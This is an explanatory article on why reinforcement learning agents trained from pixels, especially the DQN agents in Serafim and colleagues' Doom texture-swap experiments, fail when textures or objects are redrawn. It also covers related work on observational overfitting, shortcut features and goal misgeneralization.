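# How reinforcement learning agents cope when textures and objects change appearance

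## How an agent learns from pixels, and what changes when a game is redrawn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Since 2013, researchers have trained agents to play video games from the picture on the screen, without a list of what the picture contains. Many of these agents play very well but lose the skill when someone redraws the game, even if the rules, layout and goal stay the same. New wall textures or a different image for the same monster can be enough. Robots face a similar problem. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, mention cameras set at a slightly different angle, sensors that wear out and parts that engineers upgrade.

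### One room, one monster

A small example makes the vocabulary concrete. It comes from Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues, in *Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games*, a paper of 2020 whose agents mostly failed once the textures changed. The setting is a square room in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. The agent starts in the middle of one side. A monster appears at a random spot on the opposite side and stays there. The agent can move left, move right or shoot, and one hit kills the monster. (In the experiment these are three buttons, which combine into eight possible actions. Three are enough here.)

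At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the room, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number. Each time step subtracts 1 point, each shot subtracts 5, and killing the monster adds 100. The episode ends when the monster is killed or after 300 time steps. Serafim and colleagues put the total at 95 for an episode in which the monster appears straight ahead and the agent fires at once. They found that a mean of around 75 over many episodes indicates optimal play, since the agent usually has to walk first.

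The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Suppose the monster stands two steps to the left, and count the killing shot as 95. The best episode is to move left twice and then shoot, with rewards of −1, −1 and 95. With γ = 0.99, the setting in the Doom experiment, the return is −1 − 0.99 + 0.9801 × 95, or about 91.1. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return.

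### From image to action

The deep Q-network, or DQN, made learning from pixels practical. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested it on seven Atari games. The network received the screen, the score changes, an end-of-game signal and the set of possible actions, but not the emulator's internal state. It beat earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

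The network is convolutional. Its first layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it and responds strongly to a certain pattern of light and dark. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, which lets it detect larger patterns. In the Doom room, the input is a grey image of 64 by 48 pixels. Two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, turn it into 8,960 numbers, a further layer condenses these to 512, and the last layer outputs one number per action. The part that turns the image into numbers the policy can act on is called the encoder.

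Each output is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. With the monster two steps to the left, correct values would be about 91.1 for moving left, 87.3 for moving right (two wasted steps) and 84.2 for shooting (a wasted step and a wasted shot). DQN takes the action with the largest value.

At the start of training, the network's value estimates are random. The agent takes actions, often at random, and after each step the algorithm compares the network's estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next picture. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. The killing shot ends the episode, so its target is just the reward, 95. Once the network has learned the value of that shot, the target for the step before it is −1 + 0.99 × 95, or about 93. The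 network learns the values of earlier steps in the same way, working back from the end of the episode to the beginning.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, is a policy-gradient method. *Back to Basics* (2018) explains that a policy-gradient network directly outputs a probability for every action, whereas DQN estimates each action's value and chooses the action with the highest. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. Both algorithms can use the same convolutional encoder as the front half of the network.

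The reward does not identify the monster in either algorithm. It is a single number, and training adjusts the weights to predict that number better or make it larger. If the training monster were the only dark patch in front of a pale wall, a network that responds to "dark patch left of centre" and one that responds to "monster left of centre" would give identical outputs on every training picture and earn identical rewards. More play in that room would not favour the second network over the first.

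*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that, in the Atari work, a network trained for one game could not play another game well. This is unsurprising because different games have different rules. Failure would be more surprising in a redrawn game, where the old way of playing is still right.

### Appearance shift, defined

Write s for the underlying state, the facts that determine what happens next. In the room these are the positions of the agent and the monster. Write f_c for the rendering, the mapping from the underlying state to the image that the agent receives, where c stands for the appearance: textures, colours, sprites, lighting. The agent's observation is then

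o = f_c(s).

The probability of the next state, T(s′ | s, a), and the reward, R(s, a), depend on the state s and the action a, but not on the appearance c. An appearance shift changes the appearance from c to c′ but leaves T, R, the starting positions and the available actions unchanged.

An appearance shift is a special case of the contextual Markov decision process, the framework that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses for the whole field. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The contextual version is a family of such tasks, indexed by a context that stays fixed during an episode and may change between episodes. A context can be a level number, a random seed or a list of settings. It may alter the rewards, the transitions, the starting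 state and the observations, but under an appearance shift it alters only the observations.

Some redrawings don't fit the formula o = f_c(s) exactly. If the walls carry an animated pattern, the same state can produce many different pictures. Letting each state produce pictures with certain probabilities solves this, and the argument that follows still works as long as no two states can produce the same picture.

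### Why the right way to play survives

Here, π* is an optimal policy for an agent that can read the underlying state s directly. If every picture under appearance c comes from exactly one state, a decoder g_c can recover s from f_c(s). A policy for pictures can then decode each picture and apply π* to the resulting state.

At the first step the decoder returns the true state, so the new policy picks its action with the same probabilities as π*. The transitions and rewards do not depend on c, so the next state and reward also have the same probabilities as under π*. The same holds at every later step, so the new policy's expected return equals that of π*. No policy that acts on pictures can do better, because f_c turns any such policy into a policy on states, and π* is the best of those. The maximum return is therefore the same for every c that permits decoding.

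In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) gave the name "block structure" to the condition that each observation determines its state. They proved that under this and some further assumptions, an agent can learn the decoder from experience, and that the amount of data it needs depends on the number of underlying states but not explicitly on the number of possible images. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result in similar terms, saying that a good decoder reduces the problem to one with a small table of states.

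A single policy that is optimal under all appearances requires a further assumption. Mahajan and Zhang assume that the same picture never arises from two different states, even under two different appearances. Suppose a room is shown either normally or flipped left to right, with the controls unchanged. Each version is perfectly decodable on its own, but when a monster appears on the left of the screen, the agent should move left in one version and right in the other. An agent that sees a single picture, with no hint about the flip, cannot be right in both. New textures rarely create such a conflict.

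In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that tests should be designed so that a single policy is optimal in every training and test environment. They argue that random textures meet this requirement because a new texture does not change the best action. They add that a policy can maximise reward in the training environments without being optimal in every test environment.

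Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, give a linear case in which the algebra is short. They kept the task fixed and built each observation from two blocks of numbers. The first block, Ws, is the same in every level. The second, V_θ s, uses a matrix that they drew at random for each level θ. Both matrices preserve the state completely, so that WᵀW and V_θᵀV_θ are identity matrices. If the best action is Ps, the agent can read the state from the first block, from the second, or from any mixture of the two:

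α P Wᵀ(Ws) + (1 − α) P V_θᵀ(V_θ s) = Ps, for every α.

All of these policies are equally good on one training level. In a new level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α) P V_θᵀV_θ′ s, which generally has little to do with the right action, so only α = 1 is reliable. The task has a perfect solution in every level, but training can produce a mapping from observations to actions that fails in new ones. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and Li, 2024) reaches a compatible result for tests with distractors, which are visible things irrelevant to the task. In its theory, the most critical factor is the distance between the network's internal representations of the training and test environments.

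### Testing without further training

To find out whether an agent depends on the old appearance, researchers train it under one set of appearances, then run it under another without further training. This is called zero-shot evaluation. The agent's designers get no data from the changed environment either, but the agent may still use what it observed earlier in the same episode. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained every agent on clean images and tested it under seven types of visual distraction, using ten simulated control and manipulation tasks. Most earlier work had used two types, changed background colours and background videos.

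The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss. Let J_train be the policy's expected return under the training appearances and J_test its expected return under the changed ones. Then

gap = J_train − J_test.

If a hypothetical agent averages 70 points in the original Doom room and 10 points after someone repaints the walls, its gap is 60 points.

The gap between training and test scores can mislead when reported alone. An agent that never moves or fires loses a point per time step until the episode times out, whatever the walls look like, so its gap is zero. A method can also shrink the gap by making the agent worse in training. Kirk and colleagues still find the gap useful when the test tasks differ a lot from the eventual application, because a small gap gives some assurance that performance will hold up elsewhere. They advise reporting the test score first and the gap beside it.

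The difficulty of the test also depends on how much the test appearances differ from the training ones. If a designer trains an agent on 200 random colour schemes and tests it on new schemes from the same generator, the test is much easier than one that uses a texture outside the generator's range. An agent trained in only one version of the room has had no variation to learn from.

### When more than the picture changes

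An earlier version of *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted 52 environments by whether the states, dynamics, observations or reward vary between training and test. Only 10 varied just the observations, while 32 mixed several kinds of variation. A poor score on a mixed test is hard to interpret because the agent may have misread the picture or may not know what to do.

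Adding a pillar in the middle of the Doom room, or a second monster, would change the layout. The agent would then meet states that never came up in training, and even if it knew every position exactly, it would not know whether to go round the pillar on the left or the right. A slippery floor or a monster that takes two hits would change the dynamics. The transitions T would then be different, and the best action might be too. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. The robot cannot distinguish strong gravity from weak, and no policy that acts on that observation alone can be optimal in both.

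The last case looks like an appearance shift, but the proof doesn't hold for it. If the monster is painted exactly like the wall behind it, the rules stay the same, but every position of the monster gives the same picture. No decoder exists, so the best achievable return drops regardless of what the agent learned. This depends on the image that reaches the network, which may contain less information than the one on the screen. The Doom agents receive greyscale images, so they couldn't see a red monster against a green wall of equal brightness, even though a person looking at the screen easily could.

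Images often lack information the agent needs, even before anyone changes the textures. A single picture doesn't show how fast things move, so Mnih and colleagues fed their network the last four frames together. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) bound how much return an agent can lose because of such gaps. They define the error at each step as one minus the probability of the most likely state given everything observed so far, averaged over many episodes. Suppose the agent guesses a state according to those probabilities and acts as the state-based policy would. If returns range from 0 to 1, it loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the episode. An average error of 1 per cent at each of ten steps therefore reduces the return by at most 0.2. In their tests on simulated walking robots, some error in predicting the state persisted, especially early in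 an episode, though they caution that imperfect training could also explain it. The Doom monster stands still and in full view, so one picture is normally enough to locate it.

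## The Doom experiments in which only the textures changed

Serafim and colleagues made four versions of a Doom room with different textures, trained one DQN agent in each version and tested every agent in all four. The size of the room, the monster's behaviour, the buttons and the rewards stayed the same, so the experiment closely fits the definition of an appearance shift and isolates the effect of new textures fairly well.

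### Four versions of one room

Basic is the scene that comes with ViZDoom. It has brick walls, a wooden floor, a grey grid on the ceiling and the default monster. Caco keeps the room and swaps the monster for a Cacodemon, a mostly red creature from the original Doom. Flat imitates an older, low-resolution release, with dark brown walls, a light brown floor, a grey ceiling and a plain dark blue rectangle for a monster. Animated imitates a lavish update, with moving coloured patterns on the walls, floor and ceiling, and has the same monster as Basic.

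Serafim and colleagues gave each agent one grey image at a time, partly to stop the network from relying on colour. Training ran for 5,000 episodes. The agent acted at random for the first tenth of training, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to 10 per cent and stayed there for the last 40 per cent of training. The agent repeated each chosen action for eight frames, because consecutive frames are so alike that storing all of them makes learning harder.

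During testing, the network stayed fixed and the agent always took the action with the highest estimated value. Every agent played the same list of episodes, so the monster appeared in the same places for all of them.

### One success in twelve

The table gives the mean scores that Serafim and colleagues measured. Each row is a trained agent, and each column is a scene it played in.

| Agent trained in | Basic | Caco | Flat | Animated |
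|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.96 | 30.59 | 73.35 | −152.01 |
| Caco | 15.29 | 80.01 | −103.23 | −233.39 |
| Flat | −239.87 | −240.92 | 77.17 | −224.08 |
| Animated | −67.57 | −117.82 | −104.91 | 70.33 |

Each of the four agents learned the scene it was trained on. Only the Animated agent fell short of the optimal mean score of about 75, though it also moved to the correct side and tried to kill the monster quickly. So none of the scenes is too hard for this network to learn, and the agents' low scores in other scenes come from the change of scene.

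Only one of the twelve switches worked, the one from Basic to Flat. The Basic agent scored 73.35 in Flat, less than three points below its score in Basic. It also behaved properly, moving towards the blue rectangle and trying to kill it with a single shot. When the Flat agent was tested in Basic, it stood in the middle of its side of the room and never fired, and its generalisation gap was 317 points. By any ordinary measure, the visual difference between two scenes is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this result alone, and what the agent learned from its own scene also matters.

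The other agents failed in various ways. The Basic agent in Caco wandered left and right at random, firing constantly, and the Caco agent did much the same in Basic. In Animated, the Basic agent went to the far left in every episode and stayed there shooting, so it killed the monster only when the monster appeared on that side. The Animated agent in Caco first fired from the centre, then drifted to the right-hand side and got stuck. Most agents fired continuously outside their own scene, even though every shot lowers the score by 5 points.

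Serafim and colleagues concluded that such an agent needs retraining whenever the visuals change, even if the problem doesn't.

### What a mean score can hide

The group's follow-up makes these scores easier to read. Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues, in *Assessing the Robustness of Deep Q-Network Agents to Changes on Game Object* (2021), state that an agent which never moves or shoots scores −240, and that the worst possible score is −345. (At one point per time step, 300 steps ought to cost 300 points. Neither paper explains the difference.)

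An episode without a kill therefore scores about −240 at best, and one with a kill scores at most 95, so the Basic agent's mean of 30.59 in Caco requires a kill in at least 80 per cent of episodes. The agent may have managed this without finding the monster by sight. Its behaviour was roughly to walk back and forth firing, and a player who does that will eventually hit a stationary target wherever it stands. Neither paper reports the score of a scripted player that does the same, so it is hard to say how much of the 30.59, if any, depended on the picture.

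Quite different behaviours can produce similar low scores. The Flat agent did nothing in Basic and scored −239.87. In Animated it stood still but fired repeatedly, and scored −224.08. If each failure scored −345 and each kill scored 95, it hit the monster in about 27 per cent of Animated episodes, presumably those in which the monster appeared straight ahead.

A score of −240 can also come from a fairly small mistake. The eight possible actions include pressing no button. In the simplified example with the monster two steps to the left, the correct value of moving left was 91.1, and the correct value of waiting one step first is −1 + 0.99 × 91.1, or about 89.2. (The gap is somewhat wider for the real agents, which hold each action for several frames.) If new textures push the estimate for waiting above the estimate for moving, the agent waits. The monster stands still, so the next picture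 is nearly identical, and the agent keeps waiting until time runs out. An agent could therefore stand still even if its network still responds to the monster's position and only ranks one action slightly wrong, whereas the 2020 paper takes standing still as a strong sign that the agent could not understand the input.

*KAGE-Bench* (2026) changes one visual factor at a time for agents trained with PPO. Under several of these changes, the agents still moved forward but no longer completed the task. The return alone can hide this failure, which is another reason to look at the agents' behaviour as well.

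### Changing one object at a time

When every texture changes at once, researchers can't tell which change hurt an agent's performance. In their 2021 study, Serafim and colleagues tested four previously trained networks in rooms that combined textures from different scenes, such as the monster and ceiling from Basic with the walls and floor from Flat. Including the four original scenes, there were 24 rooms. Each agent played 200 episodes per room, repeating each action for four frames instead of eight.

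The Flat agent produced the clearest pattern, with scores that depended on the monster's appearance and hardly at all on the background. Of the sixteen rooms that combine parts of Basic and Flat, eight contain Flat's blue rectangle in place of the default monster. The agent scored between 75.45 and 76.71 in those rooms and between −240.90 and −237.64 in the other eight. It scored 75.57 with the blue rectangle against Basic's walls, floor and ceiling, but −238.76 with the default monster against Flat's plain ones.

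This corrects part of the 2020 paper, whose authors suggested that the Flat agent failed in Basic and Caco partly because it could not understand their background textures. In the mixed rooms, the agent plays perfectly well in front of those textures as long as the target is the blue rectangle.

The result also explains half of the asymmetry. The Flat agent fails in Basic because of the monster. The Basic agent copes with the opposite change, scoring 77.79 when the blue rectangle was the only change to its scene. The Basic agent may have learned to respond to a dark patch of about the right size, which the rectangle also provides, while the Flat agent may have come to need a large uniform block, which the detailed monster doesn't provide. The experiments don't test this explanation.

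With the Animated scene the pattern is different. The monster is the same in Basic and Animated, so only the walls, floor and ceiling can vary. These are the scores that Serafim and colleagues report for all eight rooms:

| Animated surfaces | Basic agent | Animated agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (Basic) | 76.92 | −54.40 |
| Ceiling | −88.53 | −50.23 |
| Walls | 57.28 | −24.18 |
| Floor | −152.02 | 53.49 |
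| Ceiling and walls | −55.76 | −33.94 |
| Ceiling and floor | −126.31 | 62.20 |
| Floor and walls | −137.80 | 63.63 |
| All (Animated) | −140.79 | 71.33 |

Animating only the floor lowered the Basic agent's score from 76.92 to −152.02, although the monster's texture was unchanged. This happens to be almost exactly the agent's 2020 score for the complete Animated scene, which gave −140.79 in the 2021 tests. Animating the ceiling as well as the floor raised the score slightly. Even with animated walls, where it scored 57.28, the agent fired constantly regardless of where the monster stood.

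The Animated agent depended on the floor in the opposite way. Its mean score was between 53.49 and 71.33 in the four rooms with an animated floor and negative in each of the four without one. It had learned to move towards the monster, but sometimes fired before the monster was in front of it.

Serafim and colleagues found no single object that explained the results of all the agents. The monster mattered most for the Flat agent, while the floor mattered most for both the Basic and Animated agents when the animated surfaces varied. In *KAGE-Bench*, changes to the background and lighting often made success collapse, but changes to the look of the agent's own character did comparatively little harm. Its agents used a different algorithm, so sensitivity to backgrounds isn't limited to DQN or to this one room.

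### Blending two scenes

In a second experiment, Serafim and colleagues blended each of the other scenes into Basic. At 25 per cent Animated, for instance, each pixel value is three quarters Basic and one quarter Animated.

| Blend and agent | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caco: Basic agent | 76.92 | 68.14 | 51.58 | 48.54 | 29.46 |
| Caco: Caco agent | 16.55 | 63.45 | 75.42 | 78.69 | 81.00 |
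| Animated: Basic agent | 76.92 | 79.36 | 73.15 | −133.25 | −140.79 |
| Animated: Animated agent | −54.40 | −51.60 | 22.47 | 64.74 | 71.33 |

The Basic agent's score fell fairly steadily as the default monster was blended into a Cacodemon. The Caco agent's score rose from 16.55 with the default monster to 63.45 with only a 25 per cent blend of the Cacodemon. With the animated textures, the Basic agent still played well at a 50 per cent blend, scoring 73.15, but its score dropped sharply to −133.25 at 75 per cent.

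A sudden drop like this would be expected from an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, because errors in the estimates have no effect until they change which action ranks first. After that, the agent may make the same wrong choice repeatedly. The authors' explanation is that the Basic agent cannot tell the animations from the monster, which fits its constant shooting. They also note that the animation is almost invisible at 25 per cent once the image has been shrunk and converted to greyscale. These accounts are compatible, since a faint pattern may shift the values a little and a stronger one may shift them enough to trigger a shot.

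Blending Basic with Flat was more awkward, because ViZDoom doesn't accept translucent pixels and the two monsters have different outlines. The 50 per cent blend therefore had two versions, one with a solid blue border around the monster and one without. The Flat agent scored 75.34 with the border and 28.23 without it, compared with −222.51 at the 25 per cent blend. According to the accompanying text, the agent did not move or shoot at all when the border was missing, but this can't be right for a mean of 28.23, which requires a kill in at least 80 per cent of episodes. Either the number is wrong or the description applies only to the 25 per cent version and to a minority of episodes at 50 per cent. The border probably helps, but the size of the effect is unclear.

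### Did the agents learn "enemy" or a pattern of pixels?

The paper's explanation is that the agents "learn patterns according to the pixel values" instead of high-level concepts of game objects. Its best evidence is the Flat agent, which stood still when the default monster appeared. If the agent had learned that the thing to shoot is an enemy, whatever the enemy looks like, it should at least have tried something.

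But this agent also ignored the background almost completely. Against Basic's textures, it still picked out the one object that mattered, moved to the correct side and fired once. This is more selective than the phrase "pixel values" suggests. The agent could not treat a differently drawn object as the same kind of thing, and nothing in its training rewarded doing so, since every enemy it had met was the same blue rectangle.

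The paper also claims that an agent does better the closer the test scene is to the one it trained in. This is roughly true for most of the blends, but the object swaps contradict it in several places. Replacing the entire background changes far more of the image than replacing the monster, yet it lowered the Flat agent's score by about one point, while replacing the monster lowered it by more than 300. The Basic agent scored 64.25 when only the ceiling was flat, but 79.85 when the walls were flat too, which is a bigger departure from its training scene. It even played slightly better in a 50 per cent blend with Flat (81.26, in the version without the border) than in the scene where it had trained (76.92). How much the scene changes seems to matter less than whether the change affects something the network uses.

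Some of the explanations also refer to colours, although both agents saw only shades of grey. According to the 2021 paper, the Flat agent recognises the blue texture and the Caco agent improves once red pixels are present in the monster. Colour can still have an indirect effect, since red and blue surfaces may differ in brightness. A common conversion to grey gives red a weight of 30 per cent, green 59 and blue 11. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, pure red then becomes 0.30 and pure blue 0.11. The Flat agent's target was therefore a dark rectangle, and the Caco agent may have needed a certain arrangement of lighter and darker patches. One test would be to repaint the monsters in new colours that give the same shades of grey, which should leave the scores unchanged.

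The Animated scene also combines two changes, new patterns and movement. Each agent received one frame at a time, so it could not perceive motion directly. It saw a series of different still patterns, and its action values could change from frame to frame. A room with one frozen frame of the animated textures would separate the effect of the new pattern from the effect of its changing. The experiments include no such room, so the Basic agent's −152.02 with an animated floor may not be purely a response to texture.

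The most serious limitation is that only one agent was trained per scene. A network's initial weights and early actions are random, so a second agent trained in Basic might settle on other features and fail in Flat. The 2021 study can't rule this out because it tested the same four networks again, but it does show that the measurements are fairly repeatable. On the original scenes, most scores changed by about one point between the two papers, and those of the erratic players changed by up to 13. The asymmetry between Basic and Flat is therefore well established for these two networks, but it would take several agents per scene to show that it holds for the two scenes in general.

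The agents did badly in eleven of the twelve transfers, so variation between training runs could not plausibly change the conclusion that they cope poorly with new textures. The explanation for their failure is still in doubt.

### What the agents respond to

Members of the same research group later trained two game-playing agents, one specialised and one more general, for *Unveiling the Key Features Influencing Game Agents with Different Levels of Robustness* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023). They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's choice of action. The general agent's maps concentrated on the game objects, while the specialised agent's were spread over the whole screen.

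*Understanding RL Vision* studied agents in CoinRun, a game with procedurally generated levels, and proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. The two agents in the 2023 study are consistent with this hypothesis, but they are too few to establish a trend.

Santos (2024), in the master's dissertation *Revelando as relações entre métodos explicativos e desempenho de agentes de aprendizado*, extended this work with four methods of producing such explanations. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients use the network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input or inner layers. LIME and SHAP estimate the importance of each part of the image from how the output changes when parts are altered or removed. Santos compared the explanations across models and scenarios and checked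 them against the rewards. Agents whose explanations resembled those of successful models were more likely to do well. Santos concludes that differences in the explanations can help predict performance in environments outside the training set.

This could help developers spot a fragile agent before the game is redrawn. It is a correlation, however, and a map centred on the right object doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope with new textures. The Flat agent's score depended on the monster and hardly at all on the background, so its saliency map would probably highlight the monster, but the agent would still do nothing when the monster got a new texture. The map shows which pixels influence the network, but not whether the network would respond to the same object in other colours.

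### The authors' own proposal

At the end of the 2021 paper, Serafim and colleagues suggested that agents might perform about equally well in all the scenes if they learned general concepts such as enemy and background. They proposed architectures that work with game objects, such as an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs an image from the compressed version) whose output is a semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel by the type of thing it belongs to. They also suggested training agents to attend to the borders of objects, and expected such models to be harder to train. A simpler idea for future work in the 2020 paper was to train with different textures, which earlier researchers had already found effective in Doom.

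Neither paper tested the segmentation idea. A perfect version would label every pixel of the monster "enemy" and the rest "wall", "floor" or "ceiling". Basic and Animated have the same monster in the same room, so they would then give the agent identical images, and the Basic agent would not lose the roughly 218 points it lost between them in the 2021 tests. Caco and Flat would be nearly as easy. Their monsters have different outlines, so the enemy region would change shape a little, but its position would be just as clear. However, a segmentation network trained only on the default monster might fail to label a Cacodemon as an enemy, and the agent would then be no better off than before.

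## Why agents depend on surface appearance

All four Doom agents learned their own rooms but failed in almost every other room. Four networks are too few to explain this. Other researchers have trained hundreds of agents on one task, or built games in which two features always appear together during training but separately in the test. Their experiments give a better idea of what an agent learns from its reward.

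### Many policies earn the same reward

A task is underspecified if several policies earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. A policy that heads for lines and a policy that heads for yellow things would have earned the same reward throughout training. When tested, the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

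Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the comparison behind this apparent preference for colour over shape was uneven. Shrinking the picture from 512 by 512 pixels to the 64 by 64 that the agent receives made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only a fifth of the time. They built a smaller, five-by-five maze where both objects stay visible and have pure colours. Training an agent there took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

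The researchers first repeated the yellow-line training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains in. Most of the agents still moved efficiently in the test and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although all had gone through the same training procedure.

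This happens because the agent receives colour the way computers store it, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so a network can find the yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. On a black background, a red line looks exactly like the yellow line in the red grid and doesn't appear in the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid therefore can't tell the red line from its old goal, while one that relies on the green grid sees only the gem and goes to it.

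Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and the preference between lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in the preference between gem and line. The relationship was weaker than the researchers had expected, but it is good evidence that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape comes from an arbitrary choice of grid.

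One of their other results doesn't fit at all. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the goal, and expected no conflict between colour and shape. When they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each, and they can't explain why. One possible reason is that the yellow line also appears in the green grid, where training had never required any particular response to a line.

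Of 512 agents that had all learned to reach a white line and differed only in their seed, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trains a single agent could get one like this by chance, and each Doom room had only one agent.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

Underspecified training allows more than one solution, and some are easier to learn than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins for the real goal that use simpler features or that bring success more often during training. A feature that predicts reward in training but isn't what makes the action right is called a shortcut feature.

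The best-known example comes from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The Atari program moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents can learn to position their own paddle by looking at the opponent's instead of the ball. This works so well in ordinary games that nobody would notice the agent was doing it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows an agent that reaches the maximum score this way.

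To expose the shortcut, researchers have to break the usual alignment between the opponent's paddle and the ball. Agents do worse when the opponent is hidden, but this test is ambiguous, because a screen with no opponent is new to the network and that alone could explain the drop. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe a better test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, as part of a large set of altered Atari games. They overwrite the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This breaks the alignment without changing how the paddles or the ball look. A player who watches the ball should find this version no harder, but the agents do worse.

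A motionless opponent changes the game's dynamics, so it isn't an appearance shift as defined earlier, but it reveals a weakness that an appearance shift could also expose. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball would struggle to find it if the paddle changed color, even if the ball looked the same.

Saliency maps don't reveal the shortcut. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which is where a sensible player would look. Replacing the pixels with a list of objects doesn't help much either. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* points out that the list includes the opponent's paddle, which still moves with the ball. The correlation breaks only if someone removes the opponent's paddle from the agent's input or changes how that paddle behaves in training.

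### When scenery tracks progress

Agents can depend on features that play no part in the gameplay. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with rewards for moving forward, and found that agents used the scoreboard. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner, since the time goes up as the character advances. They also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as he runs.

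Two further experiments support the evidence from the maps. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as the others, 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. These gains of about 10 per cent are real but modest, so the scoreboard was only part of the problem; new levels also have new layouts.

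Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. Their formal model splits the rendering into two parts:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f, without a subscript, produces the part of the image that means the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the part that changes from level to level, such as the scenery, and h combines the two into one image. Both parts depend on the state s, so both carry information about progress. A policy whose actions don't depend on the output of g_θ earns the same return at every θ, so its generalisation gap is zero.

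Training may not find that policy. In the linear example from the first section, every mixture of the two parts solved a single level, and α was the share of the action that came from the reliable part. Suppose training starts with all weights at zero and reduces the squared difference between the policy's action and the right action, Ps. The reliable part and the scenery show the state equally strongly, so each update increases the policy's use of both by the same amount. Training stops once the two contributions add up to Ps, which happens at α = 1/2. Half of the action then depends on scenery that the next level will replace.

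Adding levels increases the share α. With n levels whose random matrices barely overlap, every level updates the weights on the reliable part, but only one level updates the weights for its own scenery. α is then about n/(n + 1), or 10/11 for ten levels, and approaches 1 without reaching it as n grows. Song and colleagues prove a related result for weights that start at random in the one-step linear case. Gradient descent can't remove the dependence on scenery, so some generalisation gap always remains. In a longer linear task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

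The design of the network also affects the outcome. Song and colleagues showed several networks only the scenery, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. The plain convolutional network from the early Atari work memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers, memorised 2 levels but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even 2. On new levels of CoinRun, the order is reversed, with the larger IMPALA doing best and the plain network worst. So extra layers can steer training towards features that work in other levels, rather than simply giving a network more room to memorise scenery.

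### Texture bias in image classifiers

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually named the object that matched the texture, while people usually named the one that matched the shape. Networks trained on repainted photographs, in which the texture no longer matched the label, relied more on shape. These networks can evidently use shape, but they tend not to when texture is enough to get the labels right.

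The Doom agents may have failed for a different reason. The bias came from training on a particular task, naming the contents of photographs, where fur or feathers often reveal the answer. The Doom agents learned from a reward and saw only one kind of monster, so they had no categories to tell apart. The agent trained in the Flat room had hardly any texture to learn from, since its monster was a plain rectangle.

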